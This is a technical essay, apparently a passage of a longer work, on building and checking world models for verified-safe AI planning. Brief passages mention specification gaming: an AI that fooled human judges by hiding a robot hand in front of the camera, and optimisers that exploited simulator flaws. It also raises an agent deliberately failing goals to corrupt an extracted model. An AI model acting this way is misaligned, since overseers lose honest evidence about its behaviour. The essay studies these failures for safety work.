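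Combining credal sets also takes some care, because in the usual mathematical treatment, swapping two apparently independent lines of a program can change the result. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and another lays down a second coin whichever way up they like. If the second coin is laid down before the toss, the coins match with probability one half, but if it is laid down by someone who has seen the toss, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) removes this dependence on order by giving each source of Knightian uncertainty a name that the compiler tracks.

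The cart's risk range can stand for one fixed, unknown risk or for a risk that can change between trips. Interval MDPs normally allow the risk to change, so Tuesday's trip could be four times as dangerous as Monday's. Treating the risk as fixed excludes such cases and can give tighter bounds, but finding the worst case is much harder in general when many steps share one unknown.

### Motion, time and arbitrary code

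Unlike these models, a *hybrid automaton* includes how far the cart travels while braking. It combines a few modes, such as driving and braking, with differential equations for what happens within each mode and conditions for switching between them. If the cart moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 0.56 metres to stop. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds another 0.3 metres. A proof in such a model could show that the cart never touches a person standing more than 0.86 metres away when its sensors detect them.

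The drawback is that no algorithm can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a bad state, even when the equations are quite simple. Verification tools usually calculate a region guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If that region contains no bad states, the system is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

ARIA's programme is investing in a related form, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. In an ordinary Petri net, tokens sit in "places", and transitions consume tokens from some places and put new ones in others. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the extended version at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to observe in tests.

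In *SDCPNs*, a post from September 2026, ARIA models a supplier that keeps customers' tanks of liquid nitrogen filled, starting with a plain net and adding one feature at a time. The plain net has no clock and no probabilities, but it still exposes a logical flaw. If the supplier ignores evaporation and sends a tanker each time the customer has used 8 units, the tank can run dry before the count reaches 8. The customer then can't use any more nitrogen, so no tanker ever comes.

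Adding random delays lets us estimate how often a tank runs out when two customers share a tanker. However, the delays follow an exponential distribution, so a six-hour drive occasionally takes an unrealistic few minutes. Attaching data to the tokens distinguishes nitrogen tankers from oxygen tankers. Finally, differential equations let pressure build up gradually in a tank until a valve opens, and replacing the exponential distribution with a better one makes the drive times realistic.

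ARIA's post gets its answers about timing by running the net with random draws, which is a form of testing inside the model. Proof is further off, since Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* is a funding pitch from a team still working out how to check these nets against probabilistic specifications.

The most expressive option is a *probabilistic program*, ordinary code that can also make random choices. It can include loops, physical formulas and trained neural networks, and can describe almost anything a computer can simulate. However, no algorithm can determine, for every such program, even whether it will finish with probability 1.

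Finite programs are easier. Many systems turn each one into a binary decision diagram, a graph that records which combinations of coin flips lead to which result, and then add up the weights of those combinations. Liell-Cock and Staton show that the same procedure works for credal sets. They leave the weight of an uncertain flip free, so the diagram produces a range instead of a single number.

These limits rule out a program that answers every question, but verified planning doesn't need one. An agent needs a proof only for the plan it will carry out, and it can choose a plan that is easy to prove safe. A capable AI might also find a proof where a general algorithm would fail. Better AI therefore makes expressive models more practical, but it is less help to the people who have to read a large probabilistic program and judge whether it describes their hospital.

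### Sound abstraction

The twelve-state model leaves out nearly everything about the hospital, and its designers need to know when this is harmless. A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system can do, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it with three functions:

- f : X → ΔX takes a detailed state and returns a probability distribution over the next detailed state.
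- a : X → PA takes a detailed state and returns the set of simplified states that describe it.
- g : A → ΔA takes a simplified state and returns a probability distribution over the next simplified state.

Writing ⨟ for "followed by", the abstraction is sound if

f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g.

The left-hand side is the result of running the detailed system for one step and then simplifying. The right-hand side is the result of simplifying first and then running the simple model for one step. The formula requires the right-hand side to include everything the left-hand side can produce.

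Suppose a detailed model includes the time of day, and the collision risk is 0.001 at night and 0.004 during visiting hours. A simplified model without the time of day is sound if it uses the whole range from 0.001 to 0.004, but not if it uses the average, 0.0025, because that understates the risk during visiting hours. This is a second reason to use credal sets, since they can cover differences that the simplified model omits. The definition above has g return a single distribution, but the paper's general definition of a world model allows a set.

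If the abstraction is sound, an upper bound on a plan's risk in the simple model also holds in the detailed one. A bound that holds in the detailed model may not hold in the simple one, because a sound abstraction can allow events that can't happen. In the extreme case, a model in which anything can follow anything is sound, but no useful plan would pass. Even with a sensible abstraction, a modeller who wants soundness will accept some unrealistic trajectories. For example, once the cart's model has dropped the time of day, it allows visiting-hour crowds at three in the morning.

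Soundness is also relative to the detailed model. If that model leaves out fire drills, a sound abstraction of it can leave them out too.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended:

- Level 0: There is no world model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data and design.
- Level 1: The model is a trained black-box simulator.
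- Level 2: A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written.
- Level 3: Human experts have fully audited the probabilistic causal models, which may have come from machine learning.
- Level 4: Somebody has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
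- Level 5: There is again no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

An example of level 5 would be a proof that the cart's software never turns on the motor while the brake signal is on. The proof holds in any hospital, but it doesn't show that nobody gets hurt.

The paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier in the top three of its eleven verifier levels, but it sets no minimum level for world models. It says that the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the setting. World-model level 0 doesn't fit the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires a world model, and level 1 fits poorly with its requirement that people can audit the model or monitor it during use. All the model-building methods that the paper discusses at length would reach level 2 or higher.

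The paper puts models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. By its own definitions, level 3 seems more accurate unless someone has also verified the model against physics.

Level 4 is very ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues trust current physics for this purpose but expect the computations to be immense. They also acknowledge that physics isn't enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Similarly, we can use mechanics to calculate how far the cart travels while braking, but not how many visitors come on a Sunday.

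A single system can mix levels, with strong models of its machinery and weaker ones of the people around it. The cart, for example, could use a level 4 model for its brakes and a level 3 model for the corridor. The guarantee about collisions would then depend mostly on the corridor model.

### Combining models at different scales

A hospital that wants to plan all its deliveries needs models of the brakes, the corridor and the ward's demand for medicine. The first covers fractions of a second, the second minutes and the third days, and different specialists would write them in different mathematical forms. Running all three at the finest time scale would be infeasible.

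A simulator may also be unnecessary. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said people often wrongly assume that a world model has to be one. He wants a model that supports proofs, for example that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. Such a proof doesn't require forecasting the weather 15 years ahead.

Dalrymple expects the proofs to connect scales by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, which other components must establish. The brake model might guarantee that the cart stops within 0.86 metres if the floor is dry and the cart weighs under 80 kilograms. The corridor model uses that stopping distance without the equations behind it, but must guarantee that the floor is dry, and the loading procedure must keep the cart under the weight limit. For physical systems, he also mentioned methods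 that track the energy passing between components.

This keeps each proof small, but the reasoning can fail if the assumptions are circular. If the cart is safe as long as visitors keep clear, and visitors keep clear as long as the cart drives safely, the two guarantees together may not prove that either condition holds. A valid argument has to avoid this circularity, usually by making each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier.

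The models also need a common language. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes the search for a "meta-ontology", a single foundation in which people can express, combine and refine more specialised modelling languages. She argues that choosing any one existing language would limit the applications too early. The foundation should handle continuous and discrete states, deterministic, random and nondeterministic dynamics, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which underlies the database language SQL and much of modern data storage.

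ARIA is funding work based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and compose, largely apart from what they are made of. Category theory treats Petri nets, circuits and hybrid automata as diagrams, so one theory might cover them all. The funded teams began with different ideas about which formalism should contain the others. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists a project that would either embed other formalisms in quasi-Borel spaces, a setting for probability theory, or embed quasi-Borel spaces in them.

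Uniting the teams' formalisms proved too difficult. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, this "huge job" was supposed to fall to David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK. By November 2025, the programme had released most teams from the main project to work on whatever they liked. It kept three parts: software for programming with category theory, example applications including Petri nets, and Myers's own framework, the "double operadic theory of systems". Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page thesis on the whole arrangement by September 2026. This is probably the document that Dalrymple said was due that month.

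Some of its ideas already appear in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). The paper describes *open systems*, which can connect to others through interfaces. Its framework includes both the ways of wiring systems together and the maps from one system to another, such as from a detailed model to a simpler one. Treating the two together matters for composition across scales. If engineers replace the brake model with a simpler version, they want to know how this affects the model of the whole hospital without starting the proof again.

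Libkind and Myers work out two examples in detail, Petri nets and deterministic Moore machines (machines whose output depends only on their current state). Neither involves probabilities. The cart would need the same kind of composition for credal sets, where the order of events and the sharing of unknowns can change the answer.

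## Building the model

After choosing a mathematical form, designers need to add facts about a particular hospital, power grid or game. Experts can write the model by hand, a program can infer it from data, or a language model can write it as code. AI has made models much easier to write since 2024, but checking them is still hard. The usual check compares a model with past events, while an agent will use it to choose actions that nobody has tried.

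### Writing a model by hand

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g, and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. Under those assumptions, a pilot in level flight with 25 seconds' warning climbs about 140 metres.

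Engineers can test each of these assumptions by measuring how aircraft climb and timing pilots in simulators. But the designers also assumed that pilots would obey, and that assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, although the equations of motion were right. The crew of a passenger jet followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS command to climb. The crew of an approaching cargo plane followed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided, and 71 people died.

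Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. Their simplest model divides a population of N people into those who can catch a disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when nearly everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. If β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1, early cases double about every three and a half days. Epidemiologists check the model by fitting β and γ to case counts and seeing whether it predicts the counts in the following weeks. The model often fails when people hear about the outbreak and stay at home, which lowers β. A modeller can add an equation for fear, but has no well-tested law to base it on.

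Writing a model by hand works well when a few well-understood mechanisms explain most of what happens. Its great advantage is that the author can justify each equation with evidence from elsewhere. Newton's laws hold for manoeuvres that no airliner has flown, so a model based on them can correctly predict the effects of actions that are missing from the airline's records.

It stops being feasible when nobody understands the mechanisms or there are too many of them. Twenty mechanisms can interact in 190 pairs and a thousand in almost 500,000, which is too many for any team to consider individually. Much of the knowledge is also in people's heads, which is why the ARIA team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains had to interview so many people who work in them.

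### Inferring a model from data

In Bayesian inference, a modeller starts with several candidate models and a probability for each. After seeing data D, the probability of a model M changes in proportion to how well M predicted the data:

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) P(M).

Suppose the hospital's medicine cart has a flashing light, which staff switch on only at night. Near misses happen on 2 percent of night trips and 6 percent of day trips. In one causal model, the light makes people step aside, while in the other, the light does nothing and the corridor is emptier at night. Both predict the records equally well, so another million trips with the light still used only at night wouldn't favour either.

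Someone has to try the light by day. If it works, about 2 percent of those trips should include a near miss, and otherwise about 6 percent. Say that 100 trips produce six near misses. The empty-corridor model predicted this result better by a factor of

(0.06/0.02)⁶ × (0.94/0.98)⁹⁴ ≈ 14.5.

If the two models started out equally likely, the empty-corridor model now has a probability of about 94 percent.

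Assigning probabilities to candidate models only works if the truth, or something close to it, is among the candidates. The probabilities always add up to one, so a candidate can get a high probability even if all of them are wrong. The list can also be too long for an exact calculation. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect just ten variables by cause and effect without loops, so in practice programs have to approximate.

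A neural network can learn to predict without anyone listing the candidates, but then someone has to measure its error per step, the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. Delgrange describes research that tries to estimate this kind of error during training. The agent learns a simplified model with far fewer states and bases its actions on those states, so a verifier can check the policy in the simplified model. This approach doesn't require knowing the equations of the real environment, as long as the agent can act in it or in a simulator.

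The reasoning behind such guarantees is fairly simple. Let L be the average error in the model's next-step probabilities, where the error in each situation is the largest amount by which the model misjudges the probability of any event. We want the probability that the agent eventually hits something, with each step into the future counting for a factor γ less than the one before. If the model correctly recognises collisions, its answer is wrong by at most

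γL / (1 − γ)

on average. With L = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is almost ten percentage points. An error of one in a thousand per step sounds small, but it allows for a large error in the final answer.

Both averages cover only the situations that the policy meets. If the agent switches to a new policy, the old value of L may no longer apply, which is how the warehouse robot's unvisited shortcut could look safe. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and usually assume either a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. The paper proposes recalculating the error as the agent meets new situations and using the result to limit how far ahead the agent plans.

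*Safe policy improvement* keeps every model that is plausible given the data, rather than a single learned one, and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. The set of plausible models works like a credal set that shrinks as evidence accumulates. After 3,000 corridor trips without a collision, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk per trip is below 0.1 percent. After ten collision-free trips through a shortcut, the same calculation only puts the shortcut's risk below 26 percent, so a cautious algorithm would stay in the corridor.

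The established versions of this method need a lot of data and don't scale beyond fairly small problems. Delgrange writes that recent work has extended the theory to deep reinforcement learning but hasn't yet produced practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

### Models that AI writes as code

In 2024, two groups independently used language models to write world models in Python. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) tested one such agent on simple grid games, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Within its first 50 actions, and with about $15 of GPT-4 calls, the agent wrote a program good enough to plan solutions to basic levels. An agent that used a language model to choose each move solved only 15 percent of basic levels, and deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels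 with two boxes. Sokoban was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, which helped.

When several programs fit the data, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach its goal. This helps the agent explore. An agent that has never found the key to a door will look for it if its model predicts a reward for touching keys. But this preference is wrong for a safety proof, which has to hold for the least favourable model that fits the data.

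In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, using a benchmark of 18 environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid. For most of them, the language model received a written description and ten recorded runs, half of them random. They scored each program the model wrote by how many recorded transitions it predicted correctly and by how well a planner did using it. A planning score of 0 means no better than random actions, and 1 means as good as planning with the real environment.

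With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs for environments with discrete actions averaged 0.91 for accuracy and 0.81 for planning. For continuous control, the averages were only 0.40 and 0.26. The planning score matched the accuracy only when the program was flawless. Dainese and colleagues attribute this gap largely to errors in predicting the final states of an episode, especially successful ones, which are rare in the recordings. If the program doesn't identify success correctly, the planner has no goal to search for.

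### Propose, replay, repair

Google DeepMind's system is a good example of how these methods work in detail. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave it ten games, four of which they had invented so that the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't have seen them before. For each game, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The system records five games of random play.
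2. The language model reads the rules and the recordings, then writes a Python program. The program has functions for the legal moves, the result of a move, what each player sees, the score and whether the game is over.
3. The system turns every recorded transition into a set of tests. For example, if a player dropped a piece into column three, the program must accept the move as legal and produce the board that actually followed.
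4. When a test fails, the language model receives the program and the error report and writes a corrected version.
5. The system keeps several versions at once and chooses which to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests and those that it has rarely tried to repair.
6. It stops when a version passes every test or when it runs out of calls to the language model.

A standard search algorithm then uses the finished program to simulate possible continuations and choose moves.

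Lehrach and colleagues tested the programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games to find out whether they had merely fitted five recordings. Some players in the new games moved at random and others planned well. The programs for the five games with no hidden information did very well. Of the five programs for games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the four that had passed all their original tests scored between 98 and 100 percent on the new ones. The exception was the program for gin rummy, a game whose scoring has many stages. After 500 calls, it still failed more than a fifth of the new tests.

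The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. In games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as a planner that had the real rules.

For each game with hidden information, the language model also wrote a function that works out what might have happened from what one player saw. In a harder version of the experiment, the recordings never revealed the hidden information, even after the game, so the system could only check whether the function's guesses were consistent with what the player had seen. In this version, the function for a bargaining game passed all its original tests but only 67 percent of the new ones. The agent still played almost as well, but a mistake like this could matter more in verification. If the cart's model is wrong about who might be behind a door, a proof that nobody gets hurt may not cover everyone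 there.

Language models can write world models in other languages too. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers systems that produce PDDL actions, state machines for websites, and complete simulators. In each case, the prediction comes from an artefact that people can inspect and rerun, not from the language model. Dainese and colleagues point out that PDDL methods need someone to supply the basic facts the language can refer to, and also need a separate controller to carry out actions such as "pick up the cup".

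Delgrange suggests having the language model write in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models that existing verifiers can read. The verifier could then return counterexamples, which the language model would use to correct its program. A verifier can find inconsistencies in parts of the program that replaying recordings never reaches, but it can't check whether a consistent program describes the real warehouse.

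### Many small programs

A single program gets harder to write as the world gets messier. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system multiplies their predictions together:

p(next | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next | history)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ sets how much program i affects the combined prediction. The system fits the weights to the recorded data and deletes programs with very low weights. If one program gives an 80 percent chance that a ball bounces and another gives 60 percent, both with weight 1, the combined chance is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 86 percent. A program that doesn't apply to the ball gives every outcome equal probability, which leaves the result unchanged.

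They tested this on two Atari games, Pong and the notoriously difficult Montezuma's Revenge. The system was given less than a minute of play from each, and the Montezuma demonstration scored no points. The system also relied on software that had already turned each image into a list of objects. The agent collected the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, both in the original game and in a rearranged version for which it had no demonstration. None of the other methods tested got the key, including a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm after 20 million steps. In Pong, the agent lost by about 12 points on average, while WorldCoder lost by 17 and the standard algorithm won by 17 after 20 million steps.

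WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map and sometimes fire bullets, neither of which is possible in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and correctly limited how the player moves on platforms and ladders.

Even so, the larger model predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31 percent of random test frames. A few impossible predictions can also ruin a long plan while barely changing average accuracy. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed the rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, accuracy fell only to 30 percent, but the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts instead of five.

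### Learning rules that nobody has written down

The 2024 system from Dainese and colleagues and DeepMind's system both worked from written descriptions. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, gives the agent no description. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover what its actions do and how to win. Its score, out of 100, depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

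*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that can write a Python model of each game, test it against past moves, and plan with it, but can also ignore it. In their first study, Lehmann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 once on each of the 25 public games under four arrangements. When a mismatch automatically triggered a repair, the models reproduced past transitions much more accurately, but the agent scored only 83.07. It scored 88.49 when it could decide when to ask a second agent for a model. They explain that a model can reproduce every observed move without identifying the goal, and that consulting it may not improve the next action.

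They then repeated the study with four newer models and three runs of each arrangement. Every arrangement averaged a score of at least 98.68, so it was more useful to compare the number of actions. The GPT-6.2 models took fewer actions when they had an executable model. The Claude models, which didn't write one unless prompted, took fewer with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol got a perfect score for about $31, less than four months after a perfect run by Claude Opus 5 had cost $2,986.

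*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a stricter system for the same benchmark. When a program's prediction differs from a recorded transition, the system treats the mismatch as a counterexample that the next program must account for. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the agent can use only programs that reproduce the record exactly, and the system scored 78.4 with Opus 4.8.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether agents benefit from being required to write a model. One version of the agent only had to describe the game in words. Three others cumulatively added a requirement to maintain an executable model, then regular prompts to simplify it, then exact replay of past observations. All four could run code. The version with all the additions scored highest in all four settings (two GPT models, each at two levels of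 reasoning effort), although sometimes only slightly, and it used far more resources. Simplification helped in three settings. But with GPT-5.5, the version that added only the executable model did worse than the written description at both levels of effort.

At its highest effort, a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every public level from a written description alone, using 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. So a strong agent may not need an explicit world model to perform well. A safety proof still requires one that a verifier can use, whether or not it improves performance. Developers who care only about performance may have little reason to produce one.

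### Extracting a model from an agent

An agent may have learned a model of its environment even if it never writes one down. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can work out how an agent's environment behaves from how the agent responds to different goals.

The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to observe them fully and get from any state to any other. The probabilities must stay fixed, and there must be at least two actions. The agent must be able to pursue goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, with n greater than 1. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, then the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

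|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. We then raise or lower the threshold until the robot changes its choice, and from that threshold we can estimate how often the door opens.

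With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error on a probability of one half to about 0.075, which is fairly good. For the cart's worst-case collision risk of 0.004, the error can be as large as 0.0094, more than twice the risk itself. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take an agent that is equally competent at goals with almost 9,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent doesn't have to learn about rare transitions, but many safety questions are about those transitions.

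They tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. The theorem also doesn't cover partly hidden environments, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

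Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help proposals such as Dalrymple's, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. That would be valuable in areas that scientists don't yet understand but where AI can already act competently. But someone still has to supply the list of states, and an agent that deliberately did badly at some goals could make the extracted model wrong. The agents in the experiment failed because they had too little training, so the experiment didn't test how well the method copes with deliberate failure.

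### Why a good fit isn't enough

Suppose two programs describe the hospital cart and differ in one line. In one of them, the lift door jams if the cart is carrying an oxygen cylinder. If nobody has ever taken oxygen in the lift, both programs match the records. Endless other programs also match the records, but they disagree about every action that nobody has tried. Rodionov writes that passing a replay test shows that a program is consistent with the observed transitions, but doesn't establish that it is correct for unobserved ones.

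Preferring the simpler program would leave out the jammed door in this case, although that preference is usually sensible. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for plans that look good in the model, including ones that look good only because the model is wrong.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures the effect of one missing rule, a tiebreak added to a small board game. The tiebreak decided about 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A language model wrote a program from rules that left out the tiebreak. If the random test games happened not to include it, the program passed with 100 percent accuracy. It was also more than 98 percent accurate in the positions the planner visited.

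To measure the damage, Aguilar Martín used a hand-made program with the same omission. Over 4,800 games against an opponent with the correct rules, a planner using it won 40.4 percent, compared with 49.5 percent when both sides had the correct rules. If random play triggers a rule with probability r per game, the expected harm from failing to see it in N test games is

harm = (cost of not knowing the rule) × (1 − r)^N.

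If the rule comes up in 2.5 percent of random games (r = 0.025), there is a 60 percent chance that it won't appear in 20 games, but only an 8 percent chance that it won't appear in 100. If it comes up once in 10,000 games, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in 1,000.

Random testing can limit how common undetected errors are. If a program passes N independent random tests, we can be 95 percent confident that it would fail at most about 3/N of further tests of the same kind. For 2,000 tests, that is 0.15 percent. But a planner doesn't choose situations at random, so the program may fail much more often when a planner uses it.

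Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how badly random testing can miss errors. A faulty function for inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks from random play, but the planner that relied on it lost every game. When he replaced just one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner using the correct rules, four mismatches appeared. A search designed to look for errors also found the fault. Testing the situations that a plan will lead to is much better than testing random ones. However, a tester can look up the right answer in a game, but may have to carry out the plan in a hospital to find out what happens.

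The language models in the study, from the GPT-5 family, never worked out the missing tiebreak, even with more data and examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules they have been given and don't infer new ones. This seems too strong as a general claim, since agents in ARC-AGI-3 regularly discover unfamiliar rules. But his practical advice to complete the written rules is sound, because this worked better than trying to repair the program with examples, and someone who knew the game could have supplied the tiebreak in one sentence.

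### Reviewing the model

In a hospital, a porter might know that oxygen cylinders jam the lift door. The porter will probably never read the model's code, so a review process has to get that knowledge into it.

The Open Agency Architecture would use AI modellers to help build the world model and a version-control system to track their changes. Existing version-control tools for software mainly compare text, which is a poor guide to how much a world model has changed, because changing one number can make thousands of new trajectories possible and rewriting a hundred lines may have no important effect.

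In such a review at the hospital, a modeller might propose raising the upper limit on the corridor's collision risk from 0.004 to 0.006, and attach a month of near-miss reports. The system would check the new version of the model against old records and list the approved plans whose proofs relied on the old limit. A safety officer would decide whether the reports justify the new number, and an engineer would check that the code applies it correctly. The verifier would then repeat the proofs for the listed plans.

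Credal sets make part of this easier. A proof that holds for every risk between 0.001 and 0.004 also holds for every risk between 0.002 and 0.003. Old proofs therefore remain valid if new evidence only narrows the range, but they may not if it widens the range.

Approving a model one piece at a time lets a brake specialist review the brakes and a nurse review how the ward uses medicine. But some errors come from how the pieces combine. For example, two reviewers may approve correct ranges for the accident risk in the corridor and in the lobby. If visiting hours raise both risks together, a model that treats them as independent will understate the chance of two accidents in one afternoon. Someone therefore has to be responsible for how the pieces fit together. PoE-World has the same problem, because each of its small programs is easy to read but its predictions come from multiplying the outputs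 of hundreds of them.

The amount of reading is also a problem. PoE-World needed more than 4,000 lines for one video game, and a model of a national power grid would be far longer. Suppose a model has 1,000 pieces, 2 percent of them contain an error, and reviewers catch nine errors in ten. Two of the 20 errors will get through. A second review could reduce that to 0.2 on average, but only if the second group doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. Reviewers who see mostly correct work from an AI may also stop reading carefully. An organisation could measure this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find.

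CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is one of the tools meant to make such models easier for people to read and build together. It runs in a web browser, where people can draw a model as a diagram of, for example, causes and effects or stocks and flows. The software encodes the formal rules of each kind of diagram, so it can reject diagrams that break them and simulate some that don't. A porter could probably follow an arrow from "oxygen on board" to "lift door jams" more easily than the equivalent Python, and could notice if the arrow was missing. The software can't detect that omission, because the diagram is still well formed without the arrow.

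Kolm, a database for very large proofs that Dalrymple described as in early development, is intended for the work after this review. A verified plan for a hospital or a power grid could depend on thousands of smaller results, each with its own assumptions. If Kolm records these dependencies, then when the porter's arrow is added to the model, the hospital can find every plan that sends oxygen by lift and withdraw approval of each one until someone proves it again.

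## Why a plan that passes the check can still surprise people

A plan can pass the formal check and still describe events that no informed person would have expected. In the Open Agency Architecture, some services would search for trajectories that are, in davidad's words, "validated by the current formal model but would be descriptively very surprising to humans". *Validated* here means only that the current model allows the trajectory. A trajectory is *descriptively surprising* if informed people would not have believed it possible or likely, whether or not they approve of it.

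The surprise sometimes comes from an error in the model, but sometimes the model is right and people's expectations were wrong. In the second case, changing the model to match those expectations would make it less accurate.

### What the model allows, what people believe and what can happen

Let M be the set of trajectories that the model allows, H the set that informed people believe possible, and R the set that can really happen. The hospital's medicine cart and the radar station at Thule provide examples of how these sets can differ:

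| In M (model) | In H (people) | In R (reality) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The cart drives through a closed fire door |
| Yes | No | Yes | The cart takes the laundry lift at night |
| Yes | Yes | No | The cart takes oxygen up in the lift, although the lift door would jam |
| No | Yes | Yes | A visitor gets into the lift with the cart, which the model assumes rides alone |
| No | No | Yes | The rising moon triggers a missile warning |

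Davidad's services would search for trajectories that are in M but not in H, such as the fire door and laundry lift trajectories. They wouldn't find the moon trajectory, because it is in neither set.

H also depends on whose beliefs count. A porter who knows about the lift door would find the oxygen trajectory surprising even if nobody else did. It makes sense to call a trajectory surprising if even one informed person would have disbelieved it, because a false alarm can be resolved with a conversation and a missed error could be much more serious.

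### Two deliveries at two in the morning

Suppose a ward needs antibiotics at 2 a.m., and the planner produces a plan to load the cart at the pharmacy, send it down the corridor and unload it at the ward. In the PDDL model, the cart can take the corridor whenever it is at the pharmacy, and it always arrives at the ward. But a fire door closes off the corridor every night. The model doesn't include doors, so the plan passes the check, even though a porter reading it would see that the cart can't get through.

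The trajectory doesn't include the door, though, so it looks the same as a daytime trip. A reviewer who doesn't connect 2 a.m. with the fire door will probably approve it. People notice this kind of error only if they picture the trajectory in more detail than the model contains.

What reviewers can see also matters. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an experiment in which people judged whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The AI learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

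Now suppose the hospital adds all its doors and lifts to the model. The planner outputs a plan that sends the cart through the basement and up in the laundry lift, which opens beside the ward. Nobody has moved medicine this way, because the lift is full of linen all day. At night it's empty, and every step of the plan would work.

The hospital should check whether the lift runs at night. If it does, the model is right and the staff have learned something about their building. A new rule that carts can't use the laundry lift would make the model false. If the infection-control team objects to medicine travelling in that lift, the objection belongs in the safety specification.

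### Missing constraints

Researchers who use simulators have often run into problems like the missing fire door. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes using a language model to guide a search for better shapes for solar structures. The first runs produced extremely high scores, partly because some designs had tiers that floated in the air. Other designs exploited the discreteness of the optics simulator. Several times, the researchers had to patch the scoring or the simulator and search again.

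*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects similar cases from programs that evolve designs by mutation and selection. One physics simulator used Euler's method, which advances a simulation in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each one. This worked well for typical motion but not for the unusual motion that evolution produced.

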